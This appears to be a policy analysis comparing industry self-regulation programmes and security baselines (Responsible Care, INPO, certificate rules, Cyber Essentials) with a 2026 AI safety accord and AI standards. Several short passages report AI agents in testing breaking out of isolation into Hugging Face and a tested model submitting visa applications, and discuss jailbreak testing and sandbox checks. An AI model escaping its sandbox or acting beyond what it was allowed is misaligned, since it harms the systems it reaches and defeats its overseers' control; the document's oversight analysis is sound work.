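A government could test ISO/IEC 42001 on deployers without waiting decades for data. It could invite several hundred to apply for free certification, choose half of the applicants at random, and have outsiders test every applicant's AI systems before the audits and again a year later. Comparing the two halves would remove the selection effect among the applicants. The testers would need to choose their own cases and keep them secret, or the certified firms might prepare for the test and leave their daily work unchanged.

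## Judging industry programmes with and without sanctions

A certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but when an industry runs its own safety programme, the member firms decide what to demand of one another and what happens to a member that falls short. In the United States, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without outside inspections, and in its first decade it expelled nobody for ignoring the rules. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), by contrast, inspected every plant and could put serious pressure on the owner of a bad one. The records of these two programmes help in judging the safety pledge that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

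### Responsible Care

The chemical industry wrote its code because it was losing the public's trust. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Nash, a researcher who has compared such codes across industries, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where people think an industry is dangerous, untrustworthy or unable to control itself.

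The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but the code did not specify by how much. A programme to use less office paper could have counted. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far the firms could punish one another.

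There were reasons to expect this to work anyway. Chief executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to see pollution differently, and good firms could teach bad ones. These effects should help the worst performers most. But Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme, since a firm benefits from the industry's better name whether or not it spends money on improving. A dirty firm might join in order to look like the clean ones (economists call this adverse selection). Once it had joined and outsiders were watching it less closely, it might make less effort than before (moral hazard).

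King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the emissions that the plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. A big plant naturally emits more than a small one, so they scored each plant in each year by

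*R* = *E* − *E*\*,

where *E* is its weighted emissions and *E*\* is the amount typical of a plant of that size in that line of business. A positive score means a plant is dirtier than expected. A firm's score is the average over its plants, weighted by their size, and its improvement is the amount by which the score falls from one year to the next.

Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and they polluted more than expected for their size and line of business. So far this is encouraging for raising the floor, because the programme included the firms with the most room to improve. In the American ISO 14001 sample, by contrast, the worst offenders mostly stayed out.

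It is less clear that dirty firms joined for cover. The association imposed the code on firms that already belonged to it, so the 1990 membership is little evidence of why a firm would sign up for Responsible Care itself. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were somewhat dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join. Lenox and Nash (2003) provide better evidence. They compared Responsible Care with similar programmes in other industries and found that such programmes tend to attract the more polluting firms unless the association can credibly threaten to expel members. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) draws on that work and lists adverse selection among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with moral hazard and free riding.

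Members of the programme did not improve faster than other firms. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than other firms' scores. This difference is statistically significant but small, since yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. That second estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed improvement down.

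After adjusting for differences between firms, non-members' yearly reduction in emissions was about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before. For members the gain was less than 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by drawing outsiders' attention to them. Over the whole decade the industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The association could have pointed to this large and real improvement, even though its members had contributed less to the acceleration than non-members.

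The figures come from the plants themselves, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also did not study accidents, which are rarer and harder to measure.

Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both from 2013, reached opposite conclusions, one on pollution and the other on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* used data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to remove the selection effect. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

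This is probably because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, injures its own workers and brings lawsuits, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. The benefit to the firm of preventing accidents, *b*, is large even without a penalty, so advice on how to prevent them may be enough. If the same holds for AI, a code without sanctions would do more to prevent failures that visibly cost the developer money than to prevent failures that mostly harm other people.

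### Adding outside certification

The chemical association eventually changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative responded to the research by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called the programme's move towards compulsory compliance and auditing remarkable and contrasted it with the discretionary measures of other industries.

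In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims some of the credit, citing a federal report according to which the research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". But the adoption of audits is a change in procedure and does not by itself show that members polluted less. Finding that out would require repeating the earlier comparison with non-members for the years after certification. The industry's total emissions would be a poor substitute, since they were already falling before anyone audited the code. Lenox attributed that decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

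### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' position, in which a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

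About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own specialists and experienced staff from other utilities. They spend around two weeks watching people work, rather than relying on the plant's written procedures alone. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the rating, but the chief executives of the other utilities see it at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to face them. The rating also affects what the owner pays for insurance from a company that the utilities jointly own, which requires them to belong to INPO.

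These pressures can reach a company's top executives. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the plant's owner condemning its management, and the owner's two most senior executives left in 1988.

The NRC's power to close a plant also gives weight to INPO's private criticism. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers had to consider that INPO might take its criticism to the NRC.

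Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and in 2011 the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended it as a model for offshore drilling. But the evidence for this success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the same accident, so the plants would probably have become somewhat safer without INPO.

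INPO's inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years, while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

### What made the difference

Rees, and King and Lenox, point to several differences between the two programmes. INPO had fewer members, regulation kept them from competing as hard as chemical firms do, outsiders checked their work, and the regulator could punish them. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but there is a simple reason to think that checks and penalties work only together.

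Suppose complying costs a firm *c*. If it does not comply, an inspector catches it with probability *q*, and it loses *F* through fines, higher insurance premiums or damage to its executives' careers. The threat is enough to make the firm comply only if *q* × *F* is larger than *c*. For example, suppose compliance costs $2 million and getting caught costs $50 million. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $5 million, so the firm complies. If firms grade themselves and the chance falls to 1 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000, so the firm saves money by cheating. A thorough audit with no consequences also fails, because *F* is then close to zero.

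Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both had a shared fate, meaning that one member's accident hurts them all, so this does not explain the difference between the two cases. The chemical industry created Responsible Care because of its shared fate. But King and Lenox note that its members shared a reputation, which an association can protect by working on public opinion without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities could not escape the consequences of a meltdown through public relations. Shared fate can give firms a motive to inspect and punish one another, but it does not ensure that they do.

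Penalties also have a cost for anyone who wants to reach the worst firms. Lenox and Nash's findings imply that a credible threat of expulsion keeps poor performers away, and a voluntary programme then improves the firms that needed it least. In the formula from the beginning, stronger sanctions raise *e*, the effect on each adopter, but lower *r*, the share of the laggards' risk that the programme reaches. Some invented numbers show how much depends on membership:

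| Programme | Share of laggards' risk reached | Cut for each adopter | Fall in laggards' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, no sanctions | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Voluntary, with sanctions | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| With sanctions, and nobody can stay out | 100% | 20% | 20% |

INPO was close to the case in the last row. A utility could hardly run a reactor without insurance, and the industry's own insurer covered only INPO members.

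### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the company signatories: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Each company that trains and deploys the most advanced models promised four things:

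1. to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that they do not break into other systems;
2. to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
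4. to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord is a pledge by leading firms and not a consensus standard, because no recognised body ran a procedure in which other interested parties could object. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came to Zuckerberg during a state dinner the week before the signing, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he then wrote the text. The accord went from idea to signing in about a week, far less time than any standards committee needs, and it lacks detail as a result. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts its length at under 400 words.

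Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. But the first point addresses a real risk, because it covers training as well as deployment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in training and testing at the time. The second and fourth points could help warnings reach someone with authority, through a route that OpenAI had lacked. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about security at OpenAI had gone unheeded months before the break-in.

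### Implementation up to December

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action went further than the accord's text. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that in October the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. A few days later, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

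The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committees is softer, with the White House saying that companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

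A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no deadline. The company also sets its own internal standards, much as chemical firms set their own targets for waste. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. Auditors at two companies could therefore check different things and both report success.

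| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Joint Commitment in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical firms | Every US nuclear operator | Six AI companies |
| Who checks | The firm itself | Visiting specialists and peers | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty for falling short | Expulsion in theory, never used | Shame before peers and dearer insurance | None announced |
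| Regulator behind the programme | None tied to the code | NRC, which can close a plant | A task force with no announced penalties |
| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

### Whether the companies will police one another

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and offered a version of the shared-fate argument. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying of the AI leaders that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and that they will be "policing each other".

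The comparison with nuclear power has some merit. The Hugging Face break-in happened at OpenAI, but it helped bring all six companies to the White House and increased the pressure for regulation on each of them. But an AI developer may also win customers from a rival that has an accident, which nuclear utilities with local monopolies could hardly do. AI companies would also be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks watching their researchers work, so INPO's peer inspections would be hard to copy. Independent auditors are a sensible alternative, provided they get similar access.

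The larger gap is that, as Duball notes, nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Private lawsuits might fill part of it. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But these suits come after harm, whereas INPO could put pressure on a plant that had not yet had an accident. A company that quietly let its auditor's contract lapse might lose nothing. The accord does suggest that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws". If the companies believed that Congress or the task force would do so when they fell short, the accord would have something like the NRC behind it.

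Better enforcement of the accord would still leave most followers outside it. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral are the only developers in the AI Safety Index that have not signed, and the only ones that fall below even a modest baseline. Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models are among the closest to the leaders' models, has not signed either. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord also does not apply to the banks and hospitals that deploy models.

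xAI probably has the most to change of the accord's signatories. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would provide the oversight that its safety framework lacks. The accord could therefore raise the floor among its few members, and xAI's first audit would be a fair test of whether it has.

That audit needs criteria, and the accord has none. A consensus standard could supply them, so that auditors at xAI and Google checked the same controls and the public could compare the results. It could also give the task force a clear test of whether a company had fallen short, and penalties would be hard to impose without one. ISO/IEC 42001 would be a weak choice as it stands, because it leaves so much for the company to decide.

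## Learning from security baselines for software

Computer security has baselines with the precise criteria that the Joint Commitment lacks. One applies to the companies that issue website certificates, the files browsers use to recognise a genuine site. Another is Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that asks organisations of any size to take five basic precautions against hackers. Both are more than ten years old, and researchers have measured some of their effects.

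### Why one careless issuer endangers every website

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends a certificate, which links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the site. Each browser has a list of trusted issuers and accepts any certificate signed by one of them, or by a company that one of them has authorized to sign.

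Almost any issuer on the list can sign certificates for almost any website. Even if a bank chooses a careful issuer, a criminal can ask the least careful one for a certificate in the bank's name. If the criminal gets the certificate and can also divert the bank's traffic, visitors' browsers will accept the fake site as real.

In 2015 the Chinese certificate issuer CNNIC gave unrestricted signing power to MCS Holdings, which used it to forge certificates for Google. According to SSLMate, which keeps a list of such failures, MCS Holdings had no technical infrastructure for running a certificate authority. This is very close to the pure weakest-link case, because a failure at any one of hundreds of issuers could expose Google, and choosing a better issuer for itself would not have protected it.

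### How the rules are written and enforced

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary consortium of certificate issuers and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements in November 2011. It is not a formal standards body like ISO, but it also needs broad agreement. Under the rule quoted in its *Voting Results of Ballot NS-003*, a change must win two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers'.

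The CA/Browser Forum works much faster than ISO, whose ballots alone take eight months. The Forum's *Discussion Period Begins* (2026), a proposal to tidy up the rules, allowed at least seven days for discussion and seven for voting. New versions usually take effect about a month after the vote, and the Forum made more than 100 revisions between 2011 and June 2026.

CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* explains that its rules are "not mandatory" for certificate issuers until browser makers adopt and enforce them, which they have done. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires issuers to conform to the latest version, as Gable (2026) notes in *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version*. If an issuer refuses, browsers will reject its certificates and websites will have little reason to buy them.

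Google applies a broader test in its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), an issuer's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it on the list. In May 2025 Google announced that two issuers, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, no longer met its standards. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) explains that Chrome would reject only certificates issued after 31 July, so existing customers had time to switch. An excluded issuer can try to return. When Chrome acted against Entrust in 2024, Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, wrote that the issuer might regain trust by demonstrating genuine change.

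Browser makers can also demand more than the issuers have agreed to. Chrome requires issuers to keep the master certificates they use for websites separate from those they use for other purposes. DigiCert, a major issuer, told customers that Chrome would remove three of the company's master certificates on 1 July 2026 for breaking this rule.

### Checking certificates by machine

To enforce the rules, browser makers need to find out who breaks them. Certificates are public, and since 2013 independent logs have collected them. Gasser and colleagues (2018) explain that the logs can greatly reduce the time needed to detect a bad certificate, though they do not prevent attacks.

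*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces ZLint, a program that checks certificates against the Baseline Requirements and an older technical standard. It runs 220 tests, each for a single clause. For example, one test checks that the certificate uses version 3 of the standard format. ZLint records an error if a certificate breaks a "must" clause and a warning if it departs from a "should" clause. It applies each rule only to certificates issued after the rule took effect. On one processor core, ZLint can check 327,000 certificates an hour, so it could check all 61 million that were valid in July 2017 in about eight days.

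Errors became much rarer after the rules took effect in July 2012:

| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The share of certificates with errors fell more than 500-fold between 2012 and 2017, mostly because the total number of certificates grew 44-fold and nearly all the additional ones had no errors. The number with errors also fell by 92 per cent, which is a large improvement.

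It is hard to say how much of this the Baseline Requirements caused, since every issuer faced them, leaving no comparison group. Public checking programs can't explain most of it, because the one that inspired ZLint came out in early 2016, after the yearly number of errors had fallen by 88 per cent. Some of the improvement came from fixing single faults that issuers had repeated many times. GoDaddy, for instance, left a required field out of tens of thousands of certificates in 2012 and 2013. Once it fixed this, its error rate was about 0.1 per cent.

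### Large and small issuers

The three largest issuers had signed 80 per cent of the certificates valid in July 2017 and made almost no errors. Let's Encrypt, the largest, had signed 37 million, of which 13 had errors. But 48 per cent of the 618 issuing organisations had made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Most of these organisations had signed fewer than 1,000 certificates each. Eighteen had made an error in every certificate, usually the same one each time. That count may be slightly too high, because a correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* reports that bugs in ZLint had put several issuers on the list by mistake.

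The 0.02 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe the web was, because it describes the average certificate and an attacker can choose the issuer. Five years after the rules took effect, many issuers that could sign for almost any website were still below the baseline.

A missing field is usually a clerical fault that would not help anyone impersonate a bank. ZLint cannot test what matters most, which is whether the issuer properly confirmed who controlled the site. So Kumar and colleagues examined whether issuers that made clerical errors also had more serious problems. Among the 16 issuers with more than 100,000 certificates, five of the six with the highest error rates belonged to WoSign or Symantec. Chrome and Firefox acted against both companies, even though Symantec's brands had signed more than five million of the valid certificates. The correlation between error rates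 and removal was 0.71, or 0.58 when Kumar and colleagues grouped the issuers by parent company. With so few companies, this is suggestive evidence that clerical errors are a useful warning sign.

Among all issuers the correlation disappeared, because many tiny issuers had very high error rates and browser makers had not acted against them. People on Mozilla's public mailing list often discussed the mistakes of large issuers but rarely those of small ones. In the 2017 data, all seven of Chunghwa Telecom's certificates had errors, and Chrome did not act against the company until eight years later. Seven certificates are too few to judge an issuer by, but a gatekeeper that mainly watches large firms can miss the weakest ones.

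Since 15 March 2025, the Forum has required every issuer to test each certificate automatically before signing it, which prevents many errors that ZLint could only find afterwards. The Forum also cut the longest permitted certificate lifetime to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 days in March 2029, so a bad certificate will do harm for less time. It also removes rules that nobody can check. CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* notes that in November 2026 the Forum dropped a record-keeping rule for email certificates because it was unclear and impossible to enforce.

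### Cyber Essentials and the attacks it stops

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against the most common attacks from the internet. It has five controls:

- firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic
- secure configuration, such as changing default passwords and turning off services nobody needs
- user access control, which gives each person only the access their work requires
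- malware protection, which stops harmful software from running
- security update management, which means installing fixes for known flaws promptly

For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews it. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

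The government often cites a finding that the controls stop 99 per cent of attacks. It comes from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, a government-funded study by Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015). They picked 200 software flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014, keeping only those that an attacker could exploit remotely with little specialist knowledge and tools openly available on the internet. They then modelled four small firms' networks and judged, flaw by flaw, whether the controls would protect each network.

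*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), the journal version, reports that the controls fully dealt with 69.3 per cent of the 137 flaws that affected at least one of the four firms, partly dealt with 29.2 per cent and did nothing about 1.5 per cent. The 99 per cent figure combines full and partial protection. In nearly all the partial cases, the firm would remain exposed until the software's maker released a fix.

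These results show what the controls could achieve if firms followed them almost perfectly, as Such and colleagues assumed, but real firms often install updates late. The results also don't come from actual attacks on the networks.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, tested the controls against real attacks instead. They obtained reports on 45 breaches from a security company, reconstructed each one, and marked where a control could have blocked it. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the first stage. Once an attacker was inside, the victim often also needed other measures, such as back-ups and monitoring. The study gives good reason to think that the five controls cover the usual ways in, although it is easier to find the right control in hindsight.

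### Whether Cyber Essentials changed what firms do

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British technology ministry (DSIT), examined what difference the scheme makes. The evaluators surveyed 606 organisations that had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

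However, certificate holders also thought they would mostly have adopted the controls anyway. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 depending on the control. DSIT suggests that they may have been more careful to begin with, or may overestimate what they would have done. The evaluators could not match organisations with and without certificates to make the two groups comparable, and both groups were about equally confident in their own security. The survey is therefore weak evidence about conduct, but some interviews are more informative. One large company said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 untracked machines that were so old their makers were about to stop supporting them.

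Another result is relevant to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that lets organisations choose many of their own measures. Of 53 surveyed organisations that had the security management certificate ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can have a certified management system and still lack basic protections that a short checklist would require.

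### The insurance figures

The most striking evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance. According to figures in the government's evaluation, organisations with the certificate made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. In a later speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the figure at 92 per cent and said it helped prove that the scheme works. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, repeated the figure and described it as "proving it works".

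The 92 per cent difference in claims between certified and uncertified firms does not prove that certification reduces claims. Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, and this selection could explain any part of the difference, or all of it. As an invented example, suppose that in a year certified firms make 2 claims per 1,000 policies and uncertified firms make 25, which is also a 92 per cent difference. If uncertified firms that were equally careful from the start made 5 claims per 1,000, the scheme would have cut claims by 60 per cent, from 5 to 2, and selection would account for the other 20 of the 23 claims between the two groups. If those careful firms made only 2, the scheme would have had no effect. To find out, insurers would need a matched before-and-after comparison like the one researchers made for workplace injuries.

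According to the *Cyber Essentials FAQs* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a large wealth management company asked all of its more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80 per cent. Self-selection is a smaller problem here because the partners did not volunteer. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time.

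Cyber Essentials probably prevents some attacks, judging by this evidence and the tests of the controls, but nobody knows how many. Most small organisations also have no certificate. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) uses government data to estimate that about 52 per cent of large employers had one in the year to June 2026, compared with 7.4 per cent of small firms and 1.4 per cent of firms with fewer than ten staff.

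### Skilled attackers

Neither baseline offers much protection against the most skilled attackers. DSIT says Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks. Such and colleagues left these attacks out of their tests, along with dishonest employees and tricks like fraudulent emails. An intelligence service that wants one company's secrets can look for a flaw nobody else knows about or recruit an employee.

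Five simple controls would make it harder for ordinary criminals to steal model weights. But well-resourced states would most like to have the most capable models, so a baseline is likely to give the least protection to the models whose theft would be most serious.

AI may also reduce the share of attacks that a baseline can stop. Cyber Essentials was tested on the assumption that common attacks need only tools that anyone can obtain. Those tools now include open-weight models, and one of them, GLM-5.3, has turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. A firm could install updates within the 14 days that the scheme allows and still be too late.

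### Which AI practices are most like certificates

The certificate rules had three advantages. The weakest issuer determined everyone's exposure, software could check compliance easily and often, and browser makers could exclude an issuer that failed. The Cyber Essentials rules are also fairly easy to check, but each firm's exposure depends mainly on its own precautions, and nobody can shut a careless firm out of the whole economy.

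AI practices share these features to different degrees:

| Practice | Does the weakest firm set the exposure? | Can someone check it cheaply and often? | Who might exclude a firm that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting known jailbreaks | Yes, among capable models | Yes, from outside | Cloud and model-hosting companies |
| Protecting model weights | Yes, among a few developers | Partly, with inside access | Cloud companies or a government |
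| Isolating agents during tests | Yes, among developers of dangerous agents | Partly, with inside access | A government |
| Listing the models inside a product | No, the harms add up | Yes, if suppliers cooperate | Business customers |
| Detecting hidden misalignment | The leader's conduct matters most at first | No | Nobody could apply a reliable test |

Resistance to known jailbreaks is the closest match. A tester could run a fixed set of attacks on every new model and again after every update, as ZLint checks each certificate. CAISI has already run such tests on several models. But a certificate that passes a test for a missing field has that field, whereas a model that resists 30 known jailbreaks may fail against the next one. Kumar and colleagues also saw a slight risk that issuers would learn to satisfy the checker and neglect larger problems. Developers could do the same with published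 jailbreaks, so testers would need to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly.

Automatic checks can also partly verify isolation. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach the internet, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This check would catch simple mistakes with little effort, but it would probably have missed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

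Checking whether a developer has published a safety framework is much easier, but it has the same weakness as checking a certificate's format. A program that finds a framework online cannot detect whether anyone at the company follows it, just as ZLint could not detect whether an issuer had confirmed who controlled a website. A missing framework might still be a useful warning sign, as clerical errors were for large issuers, but only an auditor with access to internal records could check what a developer actually does.

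### Who could act as gatekeeper

Browser makers are unusually well placed to enforce a standard. Every visit to a secure website passes through a browser, so browser makers can reject a certificate whenever a site presents it. They also lose little by excluding an issuer, because its customers can buy certificates elsewhere.

Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent for AI models that run as online services. They could refuse to offer a model until it passed an agreed set of tests, and remove it if a later version failed. But customers who want a leading model can't easily replace it, so a cloud company that dropped one would risk losing them to a competitor. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also develop models, so they would be judging their rivals.

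A site such as Hugging Face could ask for test results before hosting a model's weights. That would put some pressure on developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which want people to find and use their models. But the check would have to come before the first release, and a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights on its own site.

Business customers and insurers can turn away individual firms, but only a government could exclude a model from a whole national market. It could enforce the exclusion against online services and companies that sell products built on open-weight models, though it would have much less control over a criminal running a downloaded copy on a private computer.

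## Checking whether an AI standard would reach the firms it is meant for

No organisation can shut an AI developer out of the market as easily as a browser maker can shut out a certificate issuer. An AI standard therefore spreads only if firms have their own reasons to adopt it, or if laws, customers or insurers push them to. Which firms respond to those pressures determines *r* in the earlier formula, the fraction of the laggards' risk that the standard reaches.

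### What firms can adopt

The main candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard for AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024, and passed its first follow-up audit a year later. The certificate covers only four named services. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training credentials, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security firm Darktrace among those that followed, along with dozens of smaller suppliers. Anthropic has the highest score in the AI Safety Index, so the early adopters include firms that have little need for a floor.

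The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is uncertain. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives the 2024 results of ISO's certificate survey for 16 management standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The consulting firm BCG announced in January 2026 that it was one of the first hundred organisations certified worldwide. This is BCG's own claim, but it suggests that the total was then small.

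The number of deployers is much larger. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body, EVS, 20 per cent of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025. The EU has about 1.5 million firms with ten or more employees, which implies roughly 300,000 deployers. The much older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, had 96,709 certificates worldwide in 2024. If ISO/IEC 42001 reached the same number and every certificate went to a European deployer, about two-thirds of European deployers would still have none.

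A newer American project, INCITS 594, is aimed at the most capable models. It is to be a framework for managing risks unique to advanced general-purpose AI, such as new cyber or biological threats. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write the standard. ANSI accredits American standards bodies, including INCITS. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading developers fund. Meserole endorsed the project and was chosen by ANSI to moderate a session about it at a July conference in Denver.

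INCITS does not appear to have released a draft by early December 2026, so the June invitation is the latest clear sign of progress. If the work takes the 18 to 36 months usual at ISO, it will finish between December 2027 and June 2029, although a national committee may be quicker. Without a draft, it is too early to tell whether the standard will require anything new of the leaders. INCITS 594 could raise the floor mainly among fast followers, because it addresses risks unique to frontier AI, which a hospital with a chatbot and most small labs do not manage.

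### Why few organisations adopt AI standards

Standards experts told Roberts and Ziosi that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, and that the organisations that had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001 were the exception. The study relied on interviews because no public dataset records who adopts which standard. ISO helped fund it, which makes its unflattering findings about ISO's own standards somewhat more believable.

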